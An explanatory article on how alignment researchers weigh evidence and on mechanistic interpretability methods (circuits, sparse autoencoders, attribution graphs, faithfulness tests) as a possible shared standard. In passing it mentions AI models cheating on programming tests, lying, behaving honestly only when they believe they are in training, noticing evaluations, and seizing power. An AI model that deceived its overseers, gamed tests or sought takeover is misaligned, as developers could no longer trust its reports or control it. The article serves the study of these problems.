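# Mechanistic interpretability and heuristic arguments as a common standard of evidence in AI alignment

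## Why do alignment researchers disagree about what counts as evidence?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. They disagree about how dangerous these systems may become and, more fundamentally, about what evidence would justify trusting one. Theory-first researchers want a principled account of why a system is safe before they put much weight on its good behaviour in experiments. Others trust only what they can test on real models, and regard untested theories as guesswork.

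The two attitudes can lead people to draw quite different conclusions from much the same record, even when they have plenty of test results. In 2026, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", although he listed models that had cheated on programming tests or lied. Later that year, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on theory, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent".

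### Neural networks and the limits of testing

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a sentence or an image, is represented as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (such as replacing every negative total with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. These intermediate results are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

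Developers start with random weights, run the network on examples, and score its errors with a formula called the loss. They then calculate which small change to each weight would lower the loss, make those changes, and repeat the process many times. This procedure, called gradient descent, produces a network that does well on its training examples, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network does so.

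Christiano illustrates the gap with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. Anyone can count how many randomly generated mathematics problems it solves, but nobody can work out that number by analyzing the model's internal workings. He argues that nobody therefore knows which changes to the inputs would make the model stop working.

Tests give some information about inputs outside the test set. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n tests in a row on randomly drawn inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0003 and n = 10,000, this is about 5%, so a tester who sees 10,000 clean results can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That is a good result for most products, but a model with that failure rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion requests, and some kinds of failure are unacceptable even once.

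The calculation also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the tests. If users start asking for different things, the bound no longer applies. The problem is worse if the model can tell a test from real use, and Christiano says current systems are already aware when developers are evaluating them. A model that told the truth only when it believed it was in training would pass every honesty test its developers gave it in training.

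### The first critical try

Most engineers cope with imperfect tests by repairing whatever breaks after a product is released. The theory-first position rests on the claim that this stops working at some point for sufficiently powerful AI. That point is the "first critical try", the first time an AI system is able to cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment has failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea central to *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that most of the danger comes from having to get things right on that try.

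Alignment experiments provide limited evidence because developers can safely run them only on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, whereas the alignment has to hold in systems strong enough to cause one. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, compares this to judging whether a co-worker would make a safe dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still overpower him. Researchers could test an AI by tricking it into believing that it has a real chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would see through it. To predict the more capable system's behavior from the experiment, researchers need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes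 more capable, and they cannot test that theory on a system strong enough to cause a catastrophe without risking one.

Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not show up early at all. One alignment problem is that an AI may deliberately behave well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. Researchers could try to provoke the late problems early in a laboratory, but to succeed they would have to forecast all of them, bring them about in weak systems, and find solutions that still worked in strong ones.

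Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with space probes. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics almost perfectly and had earlier missions to learn from. AI developers understand their systems far less well, so Yudkowsky expects them to do worse.

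The story supports Yudkowsky's claim that tests on the ground are not enough, but it is also a problem for the view that a good theory would be enough, since NASA had the theory and still lost the probe. It supports the more modest view that understanding is necessary on a first try but may not be enough. Yudkowsky does not ask for certainty or a mathematical proof of safety, and he denies ever proposing to get everything right from pure theory.

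A first critical try may also not occur in the form he describes. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. He thinks society might prevent any single AI from ever having that ability by keeping power and defences widely spread. Preventing a group of AIs from having it collectively would be harder, since defending against one powerful AI may require relying on several others. It would be even harder to rule out many AIs grabbing power at around the same time without any agreement between them.

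### The empirical reply

Researchers on the empirical side answer that theory has no check on its errors unless it is tested against real models. A valid theorem about an idealised agent may not apply to an actual network, because the network may not meet the theorem's assumptions, and researchers have to examine the network to find out. Staff of the company Mechanize similarly objected in an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes passages from the essay and responds to them.

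AI companies have their own version of this reply. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025, OpenAI describes AI progress as a continuous series of systems, each of which teaches its developers how to make the next one safe. It therefore prefers to learn "from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". In the same document, OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which is close to the theory-first side's argument. More recently, OpenAI has also moved some way towards written argument. Its *Research and releases* page lists initial guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step.

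MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view and not the institute's, disputes the idea that evidence can come only from building the next model. The author argues that scientists can test a theory against observations they already have, and that they have no duty to run an experiment they expect to kill everyone. This seems right, but researchers still have to examine networks to find out which theory of a particular network is true. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is necessary. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they urge researchers to study existing models until they understand the warning signs those models have already given.

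The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejected the further claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Carlsmith likewise points out that developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that, and that the moon landing worked because engineers had first practised in less risky settings that were similar enough. Yudkowsky replies that he never said researchers learn nothing from earlier systems. One commenter on his essay concluded, in what seems the right reading, that the real disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems still holds for strong ones.

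Researchers' guesses differ widely on whether alignment has to be right the first time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now expect that it does. It quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and recover, because models improve smoothly and no new model will gain a decisive advantage. His reasons count against a single model suddenly pulling ahead, but they do less to rule out Carlsmith's cases, where many AIs together hold the power.

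Christiano has become harder to assign to a camp. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treated the two men as representatives of opposite camps, but by 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also doubted that watching them break down would show anyone how to fix them. He wrote that nothing conceptually surprising needs to change for a model to go from trying to hack into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) to trying to take over a government.

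### Three candidates for common ground

If researchers disagree about what carries over from tested conditions to untested ones, knowing why a network behaves as it does would help. They are trying to find out in three ways. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, by identifying the parts and steps inside it. A compact proof is a proof of a bound on a network's performance that is much shorter than checking every input. A heuristic argument is a formal argument that gives a best estimate based on the structure researchers have found so far, and they must revise it when they find more.

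All three start from the weights of an actual network, as the empirical side wants. They also try to explain the network's behaviour, which a list of passed tests does not do.

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. ARC hopes that a deep enough understanding of a network would let researchers verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. It wants this understanding to be expressed mathematically rather than in words. ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers such strict guarantees unworkable for large networks, so it pursues heuristic arguments.

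Christiano regards the most ambitious kind of interpretability research as "quite similar" to ARC's programme. A summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents an ARC conjecture, the matching sampling principle, as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, which could give the two a shared standard. Roughly, the principle is that an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as good as one from random sampling. But a research programme is not a rule for deciding when to trust an AI system. Whether theory-first and empirical researchers could both accept mechanistic interpretability combined with heuristic arguments as such a rule is under discussion, and ARC's own description of its work does not claim that they could.

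### Five tests

To satisfy both sides, a mechanistic explanation, a compact proof or a heuristic argument would have to do well on five questions.

1. Is the explanation faithful? That is, does it describe the computation the network actually performs? Two different procedures can give the same answers on every example anyone has tried. An explanation that describes the wrong one will mislead people exactly where the two diverge.

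2. Is it complete, so that it accounts for all of the behaviour in question? An account of 99% of a network's behaviour sounds impressive, but a rare and dangerous response could easily sit in the other 1%.

3. Can experiment refute it? This is the empirical side's main condition. Christiano says that ARC's programme meets it, since the programme makes a "specific and falsifiable" technical bet. If the bet fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

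4. Does it cover untested inputs? The first critical try makes this the question that theory-first researchers care about most. Christiano's hope is that someone who knows why a model's predictions are good on its training examples could also predict when they will go bad, for example because the model is honest only when it believes it is in training.

5. Can researchers produce it for the largest models? An explanation of a toy network may teach a good deal about explanations, but the danger lies with the most powerful systems. The distance still to go is large: a reply on ARC's behalf beneath *Returning to ARC* admits that it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. The same reply says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as the training process itself.

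## How does mechanistic interpretability explain a network, and how is an explanation tested?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, divides explaining a network into four steps. Researchers split the computation into components, describe what each component responds to, trace how the components affect one another, and then test the account by changing something inside the network. The circuit proposed in the tracing step is only a hypothesis until it passes the tests.

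### Finding features

The obvious components are the network's neurons, each of which produces a single activation. But in a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it is active reveals little about what the model is doing. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

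Suppose, for example, that two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If only B is present, the reading along B's direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a rule that sets negative numbers to zero will remove. If A and B are present together, both their readings drop to 0.5 and the signal is less clear. So superposition causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

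Researchers use this sparsity to separate the features again by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. The autoencoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, then approximately rebuilds the original activations from those values. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and having many active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

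Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in the network, but they don't show how the next layer computes with them. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and MLP layers process the information at each token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear rule, so a circuit traced through an MLP layer becomes too large to handle. They instead use a transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active at once.

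Ameisen and colleagues extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own MLP layer and every later one. If x is the input at some layer, the feature values there are a = JumpReLU(W x), where W is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold. The predicted output of an MLP layer is the sum of what the features at that layer and earlier layers write to it. Training again balances the prediction error against a sparsity penalty.

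### A network that adds on a circle

The steps are easiest to follow in a network small enough to understand almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking".

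The network had learned to add by rotation. It uses five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and does the following for each.

1. The embedding, a table of weights that converts input numbers into activations, turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number becomes a point on a circle.

2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the point for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

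3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The network then adds each candidate's scores across the five frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

One frequency would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For 50 + 80, the right answer, 17, scores 1 at every frequency, while the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would total 5 and 25 about 1.4.

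Nanda and colleagues first looked for this structure in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, and found only six sizable frequencies in the embedding. The later layers used five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. When the researchers measured the neurons' activations along the ten corresponding directions, the predicted waves in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

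Patterns like these are suggestive, but the network might also have used another method, so the researchers tested the explanation by deleting parts of the MLP activations. When they kept only the ten directions, the loss fell by half, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed the ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.7). They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. The explanation describes the other 79 neurons less neatly, but the deletions show that the activity outside the ten directions slightly hurts the network's performance.

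Knowing the circuit also let the researchers see it forming during training, which test scores had missed. They went back through training and measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they say they have no general way to predict when such an improvement will come.

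*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Researchers who have explained one network therefore still need to examine others trained on the same task.

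How simple a network's method looks can depend on the transform used to analyze it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained on multiplication modulo a prime reduces it to addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Analyzing the network with a transform suited to multiplication reveals a few clean frequencies. Earlier researchers had found waves of every frequency in such networks, which seemed to be using a messier method, but the paper argues that the mess came from using a Fourier transform suited to addition.

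### Testing by intervention

Nanda and colleagues used ablation on their network. Ablation means deleting a component, or replacing its activation with zero or an average, and observing how the output changes. An explanation can fail this test in two ways. If the network does just as well without a component that is essential according to the explanation, the explanation is wrong about that component or has missed a backup. If the network gets worse without something that is supposed to be irrelevant, the explanation is incomplete.

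Ablation can mislead because a component may never be zero in normal use, so the network may fail only because it has received a value it was not trained to handle. Activation patching avoids this by running the network on a second, counterfactual input and copying activations from that run into the first. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses it to test circuits on several tasks. In one, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the counterfactual sentence swaps the two names, its right answer is John. Researchers leave the proposed circuit's activations alone and overwrite everything outside it with values from the counterfactual run. The model should still answer Mary. If it answers John, something outside the circuit was determining the answer, and the explanation fails.

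The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment tests. If the researchers had replaced one of the names with a random one, they would have tested how the model picks Mary over a random name, which is a different and probably easier question than how it tells Mary from John.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation's implications more strictly. An explanation of a component implies that some differences between inputs do not affect it. Researchers therefore replace the component's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that should be equivalent according to the explanation. They do the same throughout the network and check whether the network still performs as well. In the modular addition network, the values along the ten directions should depend only on the sum, so replacing the values for 50 + 80 with those for 60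 + 70 should not change the answer. If performance dropped, those directions would contain information about a and b that the explanation left out.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a simple algorithm written by a person. Mueller and colleagues give the example of 17 + 25. The schoolbook method adds 7 and 5, carries the one and gets 42. If it used the carry from 30 + 47 instead, which is zero, it would get 32. Researchers take the activations they think represent the carry in a language model, replace them with their values from 30 + 47 as the model works on 17 + 25, and check whether it also answers 32. They repeat this for many pairs of problems and count how often the model and the algorithm agree. If they agree no more often than chance, the researchers have not found the carry where they thought it was.

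For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best layer and method reached only 65% agreement, and results for the smaller Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form their methods cannot find. Either way, an explanation that most people would have found obvious failed the test. The empirical side demands that experiments be able to refute an explanation, and this experiment shows that they sometimes do.

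Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because these tests, like any others, cover only the kinds of input that researchers chose.

### Scoring faithfulness

Most circuits neither pass perfectly nor fail outright, so researchers give them a score. Mueller and colleagues first measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one, as the difference m between the scores it gives them. They then define

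faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

where the "empty circuit" is the model with every component overwritten. Suppose the full model prefers Mary to John by 5 points and the empty circuit prefers John by 1, so that its m is −1. A circuit that prefers Mary by 4.4 has a faithfulness of (4.4 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.9. It recovers 90% of the difference.

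A circuit that preferred Mary by 6.2 would score 1.2. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push the full model towards the wrong answer, so it does the task well but describes the model poorly. The benchmark therefore reports two metrics, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so a score of 1.2 raises it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the curve lies from 1 in either direction, so 1.2 is as bad as 0.8. CMD is more useful for alignment, because researchers also want to know about the components that make a model behave badly.

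The method that does best overall, a variant of attribution patching, finds circuits with a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On harder science questions in Llama 3.1, the same variant gets 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, because patching them one by one takes far too long in a large model.

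Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against it. Given one connection in the circuit and one outside it, this variant would rank the one in the circuit higher about 71% of the time, compared with 81% for the best method. These results are useful, but the methods are still far from finding the circuit reliably.

The benchmark also tests whether features help locate a concept researchers have already defined, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons on this test. In Gemma 2, on the easier science questions, interventions on autoencoder features agreed with the proposed algorithm 54% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neurons and 76% for a method trained with the algorithm as a guide. But researchers must propose the algorithm before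 they can train that method, and much of the appeal of autoencoders is that they may find concepts nobody thought to look for.

Other teams have since improved on the circuit scores, though unevenly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods that three teams entered in a public competition. One team combined several existing methods and raised the CPR on GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team filtered out connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. It matched or slightly beat the older methods on most tasks, but its CMD for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 an older method had achieved.

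### Attribution graphs

In these benchmarks, researchers pick a task and look for the circuit behind it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) instead takes a single prompt and traces how the model arrived at its answer. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to customers in October 2024.

They first built a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for the MLP layers. Such models copy the original imperfectly. For a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions and those the original got wrong.

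To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their original values. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt.

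With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation times a weight, so a feature with activation 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 adds 1.5. The attribution graph shows all these contributions between the prompt and the answer, and can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They also group similar features by hand.

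One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The graph showed both mechanisms. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", and a weaker-looking shortcut ran straight from Dallas to Austin.

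Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

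Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees certain effects on nearby features. They therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the best evidence. The change to "Sacramento" is one example, and it would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

Ameisen and colleagues used the same method to study how Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one path that looked up the last digit of the sum from 6 and 9, and others that estimated the sum's rough size, which differs from the method taught in school. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place while keeping the tens. This fits their account, but suppressing the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The researchers warn against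 reading too much into the exact numbers.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A quarter is respectable for exploring an unfamiliar system but very low for a safety check. They acknowledge this, and would count a search that found no problems in a model as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

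Many of the failures have known causes. One is that the attention patterns are fixed, so the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, when Haiku is asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that features on the correct option led the model to answer B, but not how the model identified that option as correct.

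Error nodes leave another gap because nobody can interpret them, and this is worrying when the input is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malicious software in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features by default, but sometimes a model acts because a feature is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and are switched off by familiar names. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, researchers need to find out what suppressed those features. They can compare prompts about a famous person and an invented one, but they have to suspect the mechanism first.

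### Successor methods

Researchers have started to address the attention problem. Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the result to the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) addresses the hand labelling by describing attribution graphs automatically.

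Other groups can now check the work, which matters because one company developed the method on its own models, whose weights are unreleased. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The collaboration also released transcoders for open models, including Llama 3.2 1B. With the free library circuit-tracer, anyone can compute a graph for a supported model, change the values of features and see whether the output changes as predicted.

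The method has also spread beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that handles both images and text. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) reports recovering 82–89% of the original performance of a model trained on protein sequences. However, the transcoders are under dispute. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that they can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. Some of the new graphs are also narrow. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, each graph explains only one feature at one position and one step of the noise removal.

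## How faithful, complete and unique are these explanations?

The dispute over cross-layer transcoders is part of a wider argument about whether interpretability methods find what is really in a network. Many of the critics build these methods themselves. For example, Jack Lindsey, who worked on attribution graphs, and Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular addition network, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which describes the field's unsolved problems.

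Besides faithfulness and completeness, the critics question uniqueness. If several incompatible explanations pass the same tests, passing doesn't show which of them is true.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

The best-known circuit in a language model is a proposed explanation of how GPT-2 picks Mary over John. Its discoverers replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages over sentences containing three different names, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

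*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting whole components. When Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when the replacement activations came from one other sentence rather than an average, and also when the test ignored which word each component was supposed to act on. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

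Even the order of the arithmetic affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 0.5 points above it on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps across prompts first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

The average also hides large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can score well on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, so a good average does not rule out large errors on individual prompts.

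Miller and colleagues think each kind of ablation tests the circuit on a different task, so they don't conclude that the scores are meaningless. Replacing activations with zeros removes all the information in them, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Replacing them with averages preserves what the prompts have in common, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

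They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another input does no harm, but replacing them with zeros breaks the program. The connection is therefore part of the "true" circuit under zero ablation but not when activations are swapped between inputs. Three automatic search methods could recover the circuit perfectly when the search and the scoring used the same kind of ablation. An earlier study had used one kind for the search and the other for scoring, and had concluded that all three methods failed on this transformer.

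This answers much of the objection, but researchers must also justify their choice of test. A faithfulness of 87% means little without a description of the test, and anyone using it in a safety case would have to argue that the test measured the right thing.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Features raise a similar doubt, because people easily see meaning in them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies have learned nothing, so they predict text very badly.

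They scored the features automatically by prompting a language model to describe each feature from texts that activate it, then prompting it again to use the description to tell where the feature is active. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, they gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the method doesn't give high scores to all features.

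The autoencoder is probably detecting words in the input. A random network still tends to react to the same word in a similar way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" and a language model can label it. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex in later layers, whereas features in the trained networks did. Heap and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may be describing the random network faithfully, since such a network preserves information about its input. But a feature being easy to label is not evidence that the network learned it.

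In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but limited what the autoencoder could learn. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and a set of weights that determine when it is active. They froze the directions at random values in one version and froze these weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points.

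On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version did almost as well as normal autoencoders. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.69 for how well a single feature picks out a concept such as sentiment, compared with 0.72. Another test measured whether changing features could make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

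But this version is less random than it sounds. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise their similarity with some useful direction from about 0.02, which is typical of two random directions in a space of this size, to 0.6. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse on the Paris test, scoring about 0.6. They were still competitive at picking out concepts, but with roughly 74,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

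Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They did not test transcoders or claim that the same gaps would appear there, so the results cast only indirect doubt on attribution graphs.

### DeepMind's negative results

Researchers can also judge features by using them in a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to a chat model. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a detector built on a few autoencoder features should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and keep working on new kinds of request.

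They compared such detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They used 4,046 training examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training examples. There were also harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capitals.

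The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. After these results and those of other groups, the team deprioritized basic research on autoencoders.

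Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders sometimes did better than simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work, describes how the team repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders, only for the advantage to disappear when they looked harder for a strong alternative.

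These experiments measure usefulness, and only indirectly faithfulness. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe might combine many concepts even if the autoencoder is working properly. The experiment also assumes that a detector using fewer concepts will generalise better, which may be false however good the autoencoder is. Probes also need labelled examples of what they detect, whereas researchers hope that autoencoders will reveal things nobody thought to label. Autoencoder features did help the DeepMind team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could do about as well even there.

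### The unexplained remainder

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact. Researchers usually report explained variance, defined as

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, a normal autoencoder with about 160 features active at a time scored 0.85, leaving 15% of the variance unexplained.

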